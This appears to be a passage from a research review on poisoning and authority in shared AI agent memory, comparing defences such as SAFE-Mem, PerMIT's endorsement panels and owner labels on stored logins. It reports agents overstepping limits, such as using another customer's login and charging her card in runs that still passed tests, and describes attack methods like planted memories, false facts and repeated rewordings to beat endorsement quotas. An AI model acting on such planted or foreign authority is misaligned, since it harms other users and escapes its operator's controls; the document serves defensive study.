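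Part of SAFE-Mem's accuracy comes from how it stores text rather than from its rules on authority. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations between two people, GPT-5.6-terra answered 50.2% correctly with ordinary memory, 61.3% with SAFE-Mem, and 64.9% with SAFE-Mem's storage but no restrictions on use. The restrictions therefore lowered accuracy by 3.6 points on this benchmark, which contains no attacks. But they also kept SAFE-Mem's storage from being more vulnerable to attack than ordinary memory. With GPT-4o-mini, 62.3% of MPBench attacks succeeded against the unrestricted version, compared with 49.8% against ordinary memory.

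### The test with shared memory

MPBench puts all its cases into a single user's memory, so it does not test what happens between Alice and Bob. Only the test on EHRAgent, the hospital-records agent, used memory shared between users. In that test, another user used the MINJA attack to make the agent look up the wrong patient.

The check on scope stopped every attack before it took effect. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped every attack, but it removed 71.4% of the memories the agent would otherwise have retrieved for harmless questions. TMA-NM removed 70.4%, and SAFE-Mem removed 2.0%. These results are the best evidence so far that an operator can restrict one user's authority over another without giving up shared memory. However, the test was small. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 30 questions, and the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini.

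Before a tool call, SAFE-Mem looks for identifiers, such as a patient number, that did not appear in the user's request. It refuses the call if an identifier comes only from memories with too little authority for this user. This check can easily catch a planted patient number, but it would probably miss one user's definition of "last year", which caused the wrong patient count in Yang and colleagues' experiments, because the definition contains no identifier.

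Alice's waiver might pass for the same reason. Bob supplies the order and the amount, and the company's records supply his card, so every value in the refund request has a proper source. The waiver supplies none of these values and only removes the manager check before the request. TMA-NM's approval procedure also examines values such as the payee, so it could miss the waiver too. The hosting company would do better to build the manager check into the refund tool, so that the tool rejects any refund without an approval on file, regardless of what is in memory.

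SAFE-Mem could stop the waiver earlier, when it selects memories for Bob's request. If the model classifies the request as needing a rule or a permission, the waiver is left out because its scope is limited to Alice. But Alice's advice about order numbers has the same scope, so Bob would lose that too unless it also came from the company's guide. If the model classifies the request as needing only a description, both claims can be included, marked only as reports of what someone said.

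SAFE-Mem could also fail in Alice's own later sessions. It lets a user's messages establish permissions that apply to that user, and its scope records which person a claim covers but not which decisions that person may make. If the system extracted the waiver from Alice's words alone, it could treat the waiver as a valid permission the next time she asked for a refund. To prevent this, the system would need to treat the hosting company as a separate party and put the manager check in the company's scope, not Alice's.

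### The objection that everything sinks

If a memory is capped at its least trusted contributor, adding sources can lower its authority but never raise it. Over time, an agent that reads widely may end up with a memory in which almost nothing has any authority.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that a share *p* of sessions contains some outside text, that the sessions are independent, and that a lesson draws on *n* of them. The probability that at least one contains outside text is

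1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of sessions contain outside text, about 64% of lessons that draw on 20 sessions would get the lowest label (1 − 0.95²⁰). For lessons that draw on 50 sessions, the figure is 92%. The best-supported lessons would get the lowest label most often, because they draw on the most sessions. For a support agent, 5% is probably too low, since tool outputs and customers' attachments can count as outside text.

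Biba had already noted that a program could lose the right to change files it needed for its own work after reading one unreliable file, and that the only remedy was to restart it. Under a variant that also lowered the integrity levels of files, careless use would eventually bring every program and file down to the lowest level.

Adding reach to the labels makes the effect stronger for shared memory. The reaches of two unrelated customers do not overlap, so a lesson drawn from both their sessions cannot direct anything, even if neither session contained outside text. This is the right result for permissions and preferences, since no group of customers can waive the manager check by repeatedly complaining about it. The objection is serious only if a memory that cannot direct or permit anything is also useless, or if the label is applied to statements that did not depend on the least trusted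 source.

### Capping claims and uses

One reply is to apply the cap to each statement separately. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, propose a "non-amplification firewall" that works this way. For a claim *q* in a memory *m*, their rule is

auth(*q*, *m*) ≤ min { auth(*o*) : *o* supports *q* }.

The minimum covers only the sources behind that claim, not everything the agent read. If each statement in a 20-session lesson rests on a single session, 5% of the statements get the lowest label, compared with 64% of the lessons when the minimum covers all 20 sessions. If each statement rests on three sessions, about 14% of the statements get it. Narrowing the minimum this way does not help with a pattern that the agent could see only by comparing all 20 sessions, because every session then supports the claim.

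The cap also requires the system to know which sources support which claim. The firewall uses stored references where they exist, and otherwise matches details such as account names and web addresses. When several sources might match, it keeps them all and uses the least trusted. SAFE-Mem is stricter and gives a claim the lowest authority of anything in view when the model extracted it, even if the claim did not depend on that text. Operators who use such a rule can avoid needless losses of authority by having the model process a customer's message and an attached document separately.

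The minimum should cover sources that a claim needs together, while a claim with several independent grounds should keep the trust level of the strongest. Suppose the refund guide and a post on an outside forum both state that refunds need an order number. Taking the minimum over both would lower the claim to the level of outside text, so the extra evidence would weaken a claim that the guide was sufficient to support on its own. A system can avoid this by storing the guide's statement and the forum's statement as two claims, each with its own label.

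Another reply is to cap what a memory may be used for and leave the memory in place. The firewall sets a minimum level of authority for each type of action. Outside text is enough for a lookup, but moving on to another page or service requires support from the user's own history. Purchases, password changes and other actions with lasting effects require the user's recorded confirmation. A confirmation counts only for the same user, target, type of risk and scope, so approval of one payment does not carry over to the next.

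In the firewall's tests, a language model turned outside text into memories, and an agent later had a chance to act on them. In one set of invented cases, with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, an undefended agent carried out 93.3% of unauthorised actions. With the firewall, the agent carried out none and still completed every action the user had confirmed. The firewall's results were the same in a test with 3,680 web pages, where filters that searched for suspicious wording let through 61% to 69% of attacks.

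Some of the other tests were very small, with as few as five harmless cases. The harmless cases also had valid confirmations already on record, so the perfect scores show that the firewall recognises confirmations, but not how often it would interrupt ordinary work to ask for one.

The firewall also relies on accurate records. When the researchers removed 20% of the source information, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 81.4% of the confirmed actions. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. Xu and colleagues do not claim to cover memory shared between tenants, so they leave open how confirmations from many customers should work.

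One result from these tests helps explain why a cap is useful even when an agent seems to behave well. An undefended agent carried out only 8.3% of the unauthorised actions when it used memories written by a smaller model on banking, travel and office tasks. But in 99% of those memories, the smaller model had recorded outside text as the user's own history or as an established way of working. Although the agent mostly did not act on this false authority, the text remained in memory for later sessions.

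*SAFE-Mem* measured the opposite combination. With GPT-5.6-terra, its memory stored the planted text in 38.0% of attacks, compared with 21.9% for the ordinary memory. But the text reached the model in 1.1% of later requests, compared with 30.2% without a defence. Storing a claim gives it no authority, so the system can keep doubtful text for questions about what a source said without judging whether it is malicious.

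These replies make the objection much weaker for facts and procedures. A low label on the advice about order numbers does Bob little harm if his agent can still see the advice and test it. But when an agent would have to act on a low-labelled claim without being able to test it, someone with the right to decide has to confirm the claim first. An operator who uses the cap can therefore expect extra confirmations.

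### Low authority and false statements

A cap determines what a memory may direct or permit, but not whether the memory is true. A customer may be right about how the refund tool works, and the company's guide may be out of date. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) shows how much damage false statements can do, even with no claim to authority.

Karunanidhi added 360 false memories, about 1.2% of the stored text, to the histories behind 120 questions. The memories read like ordinary conversation, such as a statement that a user had 15 playlists on a music service when the real number was 20. The agent's accuracy on the questions fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A filter that had caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of the false memories. It could not have detected the wrong number of playlists without the correct number to compare it with.

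The memory system in this study, Aegis, had a second defence. Its search gave each memory a score that combined similarity to the question with trust in the channel. Suppose *w*ₛ is the weight on similarity, *w*ₜ the weight on trust, and Δ the difference in trust between two memories. The more trusted memory then ranks first only while the other's advantage in similarity is smaller than

*w*ₜΔ / *w*ₛ.

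With the product's default weights, this limit was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories copied the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the defence had no measurable effect. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity, which raised the limit to 0.544, above the false memories' advantage.

The new weights worked by shutting out untrusted text almost completely. Karunanidhi tested this by changing which memories had the untrusted label. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

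| Memories with the untrusted label | Trust ignored | High weight on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The false memories | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| The false memories and harmless text without answers | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The text with the true answers, with no false memories added | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The 70.0% overstates the benefit, because the high weight also removed irrelevant text that could have distracted the agent. In the last row, the search returned no memory containing an answer. In most of its replies, the agent said it did not know, which is better than a confident mistake but of little use to the person asking.

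Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work in a system of this kind, because any weight high enough to hold back an attacker who imitates the user's questions would also exclude untrusted text altogether. Karunanidhi proposes reserving a limited share of the search results for untrusted text instead, but has not built or tested this. The experiments used one memory system and one method of measuring similarity, so the exact weight at which useful text disappears may differ in other setups.

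Shared lessons are especially exposed to this problem. Aegis labels anything another agent wrote as untrusted, but sharing helps most when a user has no relevant experience of their own. If Bob's agent has never handled a refund, Alice's note may be the only advice about order numbers it can find, like the answers in the last row of the table. The hosting company can prevent the note from being used to waive a check and still rank it by how well it matches Bob's request. His agent could then read the advice and test whether it is true by trying it on the refund tool.

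## What could give a lesson authority over people who did not teach it?

Under a strict authority cap, a lesson learned from one customer could never bind another, however good the lesson was. Even if the hosting company later agreed that small refunds don't need a manager, its agent would have to keep treating the waiver as a customer's remark. An operator therefore needs a way to lift the cap.

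Research on computer security calls this step endorsement. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011) uses the term for programs that deliberately let untrusted information affect trusted information. For example, a program might release information only if the time given in a request has passed. The requester controls that time, so the program checks it before endorsing it and releasing the information. The check has authority because whoever set the release policy decided in advance what a request had to satisfy. Likewise, a text in an agent's memory is endorsed when a party entitled to do so gives it more authority than its source has.

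### Adoption, evidence and acceptance

An operator might lift the cap on a lesson's authority by adopting the lesson as its own rule, checking it against evidence, or counting the users who endorse it. The table shows what each method establishes.

| Route | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The operator adopts the lesson | Entitlement: someone with the right to decide has decided | Whether the lesson is accurate or wise |
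| Someone checks the lesson against evidence | Accuracy: the lesson held in the cases examined | Whether anyone has the right to impose it |
| Many users endorse the lesson | Acceptance: these users were willing to rely on it | Whether it is true, and whether they may decide for others |

By adopting a lesson, the operator can settle any matter it has the authority to decide, including the manager check, but it can't make a factual claim true. If the company adopted "refunds need the order number first" after the refund tool had stopped requiring one, the agent would ask customers for a number it didn't need.

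Even a party entitled to endorse lessons should not endorse all of them. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) argues that a program should endorse information only if whoever supplied it could have read it. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, a bidder might get the software to enter a rival's hidden bid plus one dollar. Accepting that bid would let the bidder profit from a number they were not allowed to see. A shared agent could create the same problem if a customer had it write another firm's confidential terms into a lesson.

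The advice about order numbers can get its authority from evidence, because anyone can test it on the refund tool. GitHub's Copilot similarly checks memories against code. TMA-NM requires two independent trusted sources, which also concerns whether a value is right.

A long run of refunds without reported problems is weaker support for the waiver than it looks. Suppose the agent skips the manager check on 300 small refunds and nobody reports a mistake. If every mistake came to light, the error rate would probably be below 1%, because at a 1% rate a clean run of 300 would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). But customers who receive money they weren't owed seldom complain, and the agent has skipped the check that would have caught these mistakes, so the lack of reports might mean only that nobody looked.

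A proper audit would fix that, but the company would still have to decide how many mistakes it could accept. It could decide this in advance by ruling that the waiver takes effect once an audit of 300 refunds finds no error. The waiver's authority would then come from the company's ruling, even though the audit result triggered it.

### How PerMIT approves a memory for one user

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that permits others to rely on a memory after many users have accepted it. The system starts with a single user and trusts only what that user has typed or approved. Web pages, tool outputs and the system's own summaries begin as untrusted.

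PerMIT uses two language models. One plans and calls tools but can't read untrusted memory, while the other searches that memory but has no tools. When the search model finds something, the planner receives only a handle, a placeholder that reveals nothing about the text it stands for.

In one example, an agent looks up a dentist and stores a web page containing a planted instruction to forward the user's files. In a later session, the user asks the agent to email the dentist's number to her sister. The planner puts a handle in the body of the email. The software stops the call for confirmation and shows her the exact text, its source, her request and the tool that would receive the text. She can approve the text if it is the phone number and reject it if it is the planted instruction.

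When a user approves a lesson for a sensitive tool, the system creates a trusted copy of its exact text for that tool and leaves the original untrusted. The agent can reuse the copy with that tool without asking again, but it needs separate approval for another sensitive tool. A user can also approve a lesson for "reasoning", which lets the planner read it without authorising its contents for any sensitive tool.

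The approval does not record the task, its purpose or the other values in the call. Someone might approve an address for one email and a confidential paragraph for another, and the agent could later send the paragraph to that address.

### What the two guarantees cover

Jiang and colleagues call their first guarantee Action Integrity, which means that the user either typed every value that reaches a sensitive tool or approved it verbatim for that tool. This holds under any attack on the stored content and whatever the planner does. It assumes that the software labels sources correctly, leaves stored text unchanged and displays it faithfully, and that users mean what they approve.

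Reasoning Integrity limits how hidden text can influence the agent. It compares two runs with the same typed input, starting state and random choices, but with different untrusted memories. If *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₂ are the runs, then

DT(*ρ*₁) = DT(*ρ*₂) ⟹ B(*ρ*₁) = B(*ρ*₂),

where DT is the full record of what the software displayed and what the user decided, and B is the agent's behaviour. Untrusted text can therefore change what the agent does only by changing something in that record.

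The proof checker Lean has verified both guarantees for the core of the single-user system, but not the results on sharing. Neither guarantee ensures that an approved text is true or harmless, so safety depends on whoever decides what to approve at the gate.

That decision-maker can be a language model. In a test where a planted email tried to make agents leak data in a later session, up to 80% of attacks succeeded against ordinary memory. None succeeded against PerMIT when a language model acted as the gate, across seven planning models. Even when the gate approved everything, no more than 10% of attacks succeeded on the four planning models tested that way. The language models acting as gates also rejected between 3% and 34% of harmless requests.

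### From one approval to a shared memory

In PerMIT, a user who has approved a memory can offer it to a community. Other users then see it at their own gates when they need it, and a shared log records each decision. PerMIT calls every approval an endorsement, although the user who gives it may have no right to decide for anyone else.

Each identity can endorse a given text only once, and the endorsement counts only for the tool named at the gate. PerMIT promotes the memory to "community-confirmed" if it has enough endorsements, they come from several pools of users, such as different organisations, and a waiting period ends without a rejection. Later users' agents can then use the memory with that tool without asking.

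A rejection freezes a memory's promotion and opens a dispute. The next users who need the memory and have not already decided on it form a panel to settle the dispute, with up to 31 members in the experiments. Twenty acceptances clear the memory, and twelve rejections remove it from the shared store. A panel of 31 can't reach both thresholds, because they add up to 32. A cleared memory still needs the usual number of endorsements. Users can keep using a disputed memory if they approve it for themselves.

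Users can lose the right to open disputes if panels keep overturning their rejections, and publishers can lose the right to submit entries if panels keep removing them.

### Why rejections have to count

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a bad entry 10% of the time. Five independent checkers will all accept it with probability

0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or once in 100,000 cases. But this figure applies only if nobody else gets to vote. If 100 users see the entry and the system counts only acceptances, about ten will accept it by mistake. The chance of at least five acceptances, enough to meet a quota of five, is about 98%. An attacker would only have to show the entry to plenty of people.

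If one rejection stops promotion, an entry is promoted only if the first five checkers all accept it, and the probability of that is again one in 100,000 however many others might see the entry. Jiang and colleagues prove more generally that, without disputes, the quota has to grow with the number of users who see a bad entry, whereas their limit on the risk with disputes does not depend on that number.

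Deleting every rejected entry would discard many good ones, however. In the simulations, honest users accept a good entry 90% of the time, so the chance that ten in a row accept it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The other 65% of good entries would be rejected at least once before reaching a quota of ten, and the panel gives them another chance.

It also gives bad entries another chance. Let *N* be the quota, *f* the number of identities the attacker ever controls, and *f*ₛ the number of those that can sit on panels. Let *q* be the lowest probability that an honest user catches the bad entry, *k* the panel's size and *m* the acceptances needed to clear an entry. The probability of promotion in one attempt is then at most

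(1 − *q*)^(*N* − *f*) + P[Bin(*k* − *f*ₛ, 1 − *q*) ≥ *m* − *f*ₛ].

The first term covers promotion without any rejection. The second covers a panel that wrongly clears the entry. Bin(*n*, *p*) is the number of successes in *n* independent trials, each with success probability *p*.

In the main simulated setting, the quota is 10, the attacker has two identities, one of which can join a panel, and honest users catch 60% of bad entries. The first term is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. The second term, the probability that at least 19 of 30 honest panel members accept, is 0.83%. The total is about 0.9%, and nearly all of it comes from the panel, so a larger quota would barely help.

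An attacker can choose whom to target, so the catch rate *q* must hold for the least careful honest users the attacker can reach. The calculation also treats each exact wording as a separate entry, so an attacker who submitted 50 versions of the same bad lesson would raise the upper limit on the chance of at least one promotion to about 45%. PerMIT restricts how many entries each identity may submit in a period, which slows this attack but does not prevent it.

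Jiang and colleagues simulated five billion promotion attempts, and none of the attack strategies they tried exceeded the calculated limit on risk. In a simulated community of 120 users and 122 entries, sharing saved each user an average of 2.36 required approvals, or 38%. Raising the quota from 3 to 14 cut the limit on risk by a factor of 58 and added only 0.64 required approvals per user. The simulated reviewers accepted and rejected entries at preset rates, so the results support the arithmetic but can't measure how carefully real people would check entries.

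### When the checkers share a blind spot

The calculation with five checkers assumed that their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose instead that all five are copies of one model, and that every copy accepts the same 2% of bad entries. On the other 98%, each copy still errs independently 10% of the time. The probability that all five accept a bad entry is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.02001.

This is about 2,000 times the risk with independent checkers, and fifty copies could not bring it below 2%. Counting rejections doesn't help with these entries because no copy rejects them.

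Jiang and colleagues found in simulations that correlation between reviewers' decisions made panels more likely both to clear bad entries and to remove good ones. They recommend drawing reviewers from different models and groups of users. They acknowledge that the community offers no protection against a bad entry that no honest reviewer can recognise.

### A test with up to 90 agents

Their largest experiment did not follow that recommendation. Communities of 12, 24, 60 and 90 agents built shared knowledge from simulated telephone-support tasks in τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. No people took part. In each community, agents from a single model family worked on the tasks, wrote the lessons and reviewed them. A lesson needed ten endorsements to be promoted.

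The researchers also submitted 12 entries containing malicious instructions, and none reached community-confirmed status. That is a small sample, though, and an attack that worked 20% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of failing all 12 times.

To test whether the knowledge was useful, they gave it to new agents on 24 tasks kept out of the construction stage, with two attempts at each. The table shows average task-completion scores, from 0 to 1, for agents given knowledge from the communities of 90. The last column shows scores for agents given shared entries that had not gone through community promotion.

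| Model | No shared knowledge | Community-confirmed entries | Entries without the promotion filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.799 | 0.882 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.792 | 0.885 | 0.896 |
| GLM-5 | 0.958 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

Averaged across the four community sizes, the confirmed entries raised Sonnet's score by 0.136 and Kimi's by 0.112. GLM-5 gained only 0.005, which could easily be chance, and it had little room to improve. Most of the gains for Sonnet and Kimi came from tasks about picture messages. In a separate banking test, shared knowledge made no measurable difference, probably because the agents could already look up what they needed.

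All three models scored higher with the unfiltered entries. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether those differences were statistically reliable, and the unfiltered sets were larger (for Sonnet, 71 entries against 48). Still, the result suggests that the benefit came from sharing experience and that the quota held back some useful lessons. Some lessons missed the quota partly because the agents worked one after another. A lesson from the 85th agent, for example, had at most five later reviewers, so it could not collect ten endorsements.

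An operator would therefore adopt the quota to protect against bad entries, not to improve performance. The experiment does not show how much protection the quota adds, because the comparison with unfiltered entries did not include attacks.

### What a majority cannot decide

Lessons about telephone support mostly concern how phones and networks behave, so many people's acceptance of a lesson can be useful evidence that it is correct. The evidence is better if they have tried the procedure. In PerMIT, people are asked to approve a text before the agent uses it, so their endorsement may show only that the text looked right.

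Jiang and colleagues compare their panel to a jury. According to the classical theory of juries, a group becomes more reliable as it grows if its members judge independently and are each right more often than wrong. The theory applies to questions that have the same right answer for everyone, such as whether the refund tool requires an order number.

Whether Bob should receive his refund as bill credit is a different kind of question, because the answer depends on what Bob prefers. If 90% of customers prefer credit, an agent that gives it to everyone will be wrong for 100 customers in every 1,000. Polling more customers would give a more precise estimate of how many prefer credit, but it wouldn't show whether Bob does.

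A thousand customers who each lack permission to waive the manager check also lack it as a group. They have an interest in waiving it, because the check exists partly to stop refunds that customers want. Customers from many firms might still all sincerely endorse the waiver, which would then meet the quota with one endorsement per identity, endorsements from several pools and no dispute.

Majority votes often bind people who disagree, as when members of an open-source project vote on its coding rules, but usually because the members have accepted the voting procedure or someone entitled to decide has delegated the decision to them. The hosting company could delegate a decision to its customers by announcing that any waiver endorsed by 50 of them will take effect. The vote would then count because of the announcement. But the company could delegate only its own decisions, so customers could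 not vote to renew Bob's domain at his expense.

In PerMIT, Jiang and colleagues assume rather than prove that enough endorsements make a memory authoritative for other users, provided that the memory does not depend on context. They leave the publisher and the reviewers to judge whether it does. These people could easily mistake Alice's waiver for a general rule, because it names no customer or firm.

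The confirmation gate would not solve this problem. If the software showed Bob the waiver and he approved it for reasoning, PerMIT would treat it as trusted, although Bob has no more right to waive the check than Alice. The planner could then call the refund tool without asking a manager. Action Integrity would still hold if Bob had typed every value in the call, because it governs the values that reach a tool, not whether the agent should have called it.

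Endorsements could still help the hosting company decide which of many lessons like the one about order numbers to test first. If hundreds of customers agree that the manager check is too slow, the company has good reason to review its policy, but Bob's agent should not act on their agreement.

The company has to adopt the waiver before it can bind anyone, preferably by writing a new rule rather than giving more authority to Alice's note, which would remain a customer's remark. Her wording leaves unclear whether "under $200" applies to each request or to the total a customer is owed. If it applies to each request, someone seeking $600 could ask for four refunds of $150 without involving a manager. The company's rule could prevent this, name the customers it covers and set an end date.

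## Is it enough to tell the model whose memory it is reading?

Suppose the hosting company has not adopted the waiver, and Alice's refund note is still in shared memory. The company could label the note, for example as "from a session with Alice, a customer at another firm". The model would then have to realise that Alice's waiver does not apply to Bob. Or the company could enforce the limit with software that withholds the waiver, or rejects any refund without a manager's approval, whatever the model concludes.

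Labels are easy to add and keep the advice about order numbers available, but they do not always work. In the ShareMem experiments, agents sometimes applied other users' preferences despite labels naming the source. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studied labels on stored passwords, which make it easy to tell whose authority an agent has used.

### Exposure, behaviour and changed state

The experiments took place in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. An agent does a task for one user by writing code that calls the apps, and it has to log in with that user's name and password. If shared memory contains Alice's login, Bob's agent might use it and act in her account, even if nobody attacks the system. Computer scientists call such an agent a confused deputy, because it uses one person's authority while working for another.

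So and colleagues separate three events. Exposure (E) means that another user's login enters the agent's prompt. Behaviour (B) means that the agent acts in that user's account, and state (S) means that the account has changed by the end of the run. The probability of a changed account is then

Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B],

where Pr[B | E] is the probability of misuse given exposure, and Pr[S | B] is the probability of a change given misuse. The first factor depends on what the store contains and how the system searches it. The second depends on the model and the wording of the memory, and the third depends mainly on the task.

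The formula is exact if the agent can get into another user's account only with a login in its prompt, and if that account can change only through its owner's login. Both assumptions hold in AppWorld. Where users can share files or message each other, an agent might affect someone else's data without logging in as them, and the formula would not count that harm.

In one test, every prompt contained another user's login. The agent acted in that user's account in 31 of 35 runs and changed the account in 10 of those 31. The rate of harm was therefore 10 in 35, or about 29%, although the rate of exposure was 100%.

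### When agents used the wrong login

So and colleagues first built a shared store of 763 logins from all 99 users. In the main setup, which fetched five notes for each task, the notes included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps the tasks required. Across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes, this exposure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only dividing the store by user eliminated it.

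However, agents rarely used these logins. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash used them in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier tasks, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 used them in none of 30 runs with the second kind of note. These results were not statistically distinguishable from those with a store that held only the current user's notes.

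Misuse was much more common when memory lacked the user's own login for the app, as often happened with the shared store. It was also much more common when memory contained a single login, worded as the user's own record. When So and colleagues rewrote the five retrieved notes as the user's records, DeepSeek acted in the wrong account in 8 of 60 runs. With only the top note, it did so in 34 to 36 of 60.

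A stress test combined the two conditions on 35 tasks. The researchers replaced the user's login for one app with another user's valid login and left the rest of the memory accurate. The heading above the logins described them as coming from "my previous sessions" and said the agent could use them directly. The only sign of a problem was a username that did not match the name at the top of the prompt. Each of the seven models used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of the 35 runs and changed the other user's account in 4 to 15.

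To measure the effect of wording, So and colleagues chose a high-risk arrangement. Their stress test therefore does not estimate how often this failure happens in practice. An agent that trusts a heading in the user's voice is also arguably following instructions.

### Naming the owner

The researchers then changed only the text around the login. A record listed an app, a username and a password, sometimes with the owner's name in a tag at the end. The caution said that earlier sessions "were sometimes for other users". Other versions used a sentence about an earlier session, with or without the name of the user it had served. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which the agent acted in the wrong account.

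| How memory presented the login | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record without owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Record with owner tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| Record with owner tag and caution | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Sentence without owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
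| Sentence naming the owner | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the sentences name the owner. Together with an earlier set of 30 tasks for two of the models, they give 305 pairs of runs. Naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 runs to 1. The reduction came from four of the models, since the other three had rarely misused the sentences even without the owner's name.

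In further tests, the owners' names worked equally well when the usernames were phone numbers, so the agents were not just matching a name to a similar username. Naming only the other user's login was enough to prevent misuse in 70 runs. But the agent also needs to know whom it is serving. Agents misused named logins in 9 of 95 runs without the line that introduced the current user, compared with 1 of 390 runs with it.

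The form of the label also mattered. When the record began with the owner's name, misuse fell to 4 runs for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet, compared with 23 and 28 when the name came in a tag at the end. The two forms also differed in syntax, so position may not fully explain the difference. An instruction to use only the current user's logins was less effective than starting the record with the owner's name. With no owner on the record, the instruction reduced misuse from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.

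When memory held only the user's own logins, the three models tested completed 3 to 5 fewer of the 35 tasks with labelled sentences than with no memory. They also often looked up a password that was already in memory. Sentences without names led to about as many lookups, so the sentence format probably caused them. Records that began with the owner's name did not cause the extra lookups, but they prevented slightly less misuse than labelled sentences did.

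### Tests that miss the wrong account

AppWorld automatically checks whether an agent has completed its task. Most runs that used another person's account failed this check, but 29 passed. In 19 of the 28 passing runs for which So and colleagues had detailed records, the agent had changed the other person's account.

In one run, Andrew asked for a pair of earbuds. DeepSeek logged in to Katie's account, even though a tag identified her as its owner, and charged $230 to her saved card. The order went to her saved address. The run still passed all nine tests because AppWorld's check accepted changes to another user's data.

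An operator who measures only completed tasks could therefore mistake this kind of harm for success. A test of shared memory also has to compare the other users' accounts before and after the run. That comparison still misses some misuse, because an agent can read someone's email without changing anything, as happened in most of the Gmail cases. So and colleagues found these cases by recording whose account each call used.

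A test of the refund agent would likewise have to record whether a manager approved each refund, not only whether Bob received the right amount.

### Labels with and without enforcement

So and colleagues varied the wording of memory but did not test a system that enforced the labels. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) compared the two approaches directly. Six models each acted as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, repeated five times. Some documents contained planted text, such as a false bank account for a supplier or an instruction to copy reports to an outside address. An attack succeeded if the planted text later caused a wrong action.

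In the version with labels alone, the model could see whether each memory came from the user or from an outside document, but the software did not restrict how the model used it. In the enforced version, the software did not let a memory from an outside document start an action. If a payment depended on such a memory, the software showed the user the memory's source and asked for confirmation. The simulated user wrongly approved one planted value in ten. The table shows the share of planted items that led to a wrong action.

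| Model | No defence | Labels alone | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels were almost enough for four models but clearly not enough for Llama and Terra. In all 990 cases where a model could see both a trusted and an untrusted memory and used one of them, it used the trusted one. The models differed when only untrusted memories were available for an action. Llama used one in 347 of 349 such cases and Terra in 145 of 214, while Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never did.

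This resembles So and colleagues' finding that agents misused logins mainly when the user's own login was missing. Bob's agent could easily be in the same position, since Alice's waiver may be the only text it sees about the manager check.

Enforcement depended on the user's attention instead. In every attack that still succeeded on Llama, the simulated user had wrongly approved a confirmation request. When the simulated user approved half of the planted values, the attack success rate on Llama rose to 15.3%.

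Both approaches also interrupted ordinary work. In tests with no planted text, Gemini completed every request correctly without involving the user when it had no defence, compared with 86% with enforcement and 70% with labels alone. Labels alone caused more interruptions because the system merged memories on the same subject and gave the result the lowest trust level among them. This made the user's own statements untrusted, and they later expired, so Gemini had to ask for the same details again.

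The enforced version never merged trusted and untrusted memories, so some of its advantage came from better storage rather than enforcement. The comparison also used simple planted texts that did not adapt to the defences. Its labels distinguished a user from outside documents, but not one user from another.

Other studies that Motwani cites also have conflicting results on whether labels work. Zhan and colleagues found that authority labels in the prompt cut unauthorised actions from about half of cases to a few percent. A smaller study by Kwon found that naming the source or adding an "unverified" tag gave little or unreliable protection.

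### A warning before another agent's notes

Giving the model a general warning requires less information than naming the memory's owner. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* cites a test at the software company Arcade.dev in which warning that stored text came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The foundation calls this "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary".

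The figures come from the abstract of Argha's conference talk, *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*. The warning also told agents that the text might be out of date. The abstract reports the reduction from "controlled testing" but does not name the models, define the contamination or give the number of trials. It also acknowledges that some kinds of attack remain unmitigated. The result is therefore encouraging as an example, but it is not a reliable estimate of how well warnings work.

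Even at face value, 33.3% would be far too high an error rate for a permission. If Alice's waiver independently misled the agent in a third of refunds, the chance of at least one mistake in ten refunds would be about 98% (1 − 0.667¹⁰). Argha proposes the warning as only one part of a design that also records who wrote each text and when, detects whether related files have changed since, and classifies changes to memory by risk.

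### Whether models can judge what may pass between users

If a note is labelled as Alice's, the model still has to judge which parts of it are suitable for Bob. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tests a similar judgement in 265 workplace scenarios. In each, several people share a system of agents that has to make a decision, such as assigning work or discharging a patient. For each piece of information, the researchers specified whether the decision should depend on it and which users were allowed to know it. An agent scheduling a meeting, for example, may need to know that someone is busy at ten, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

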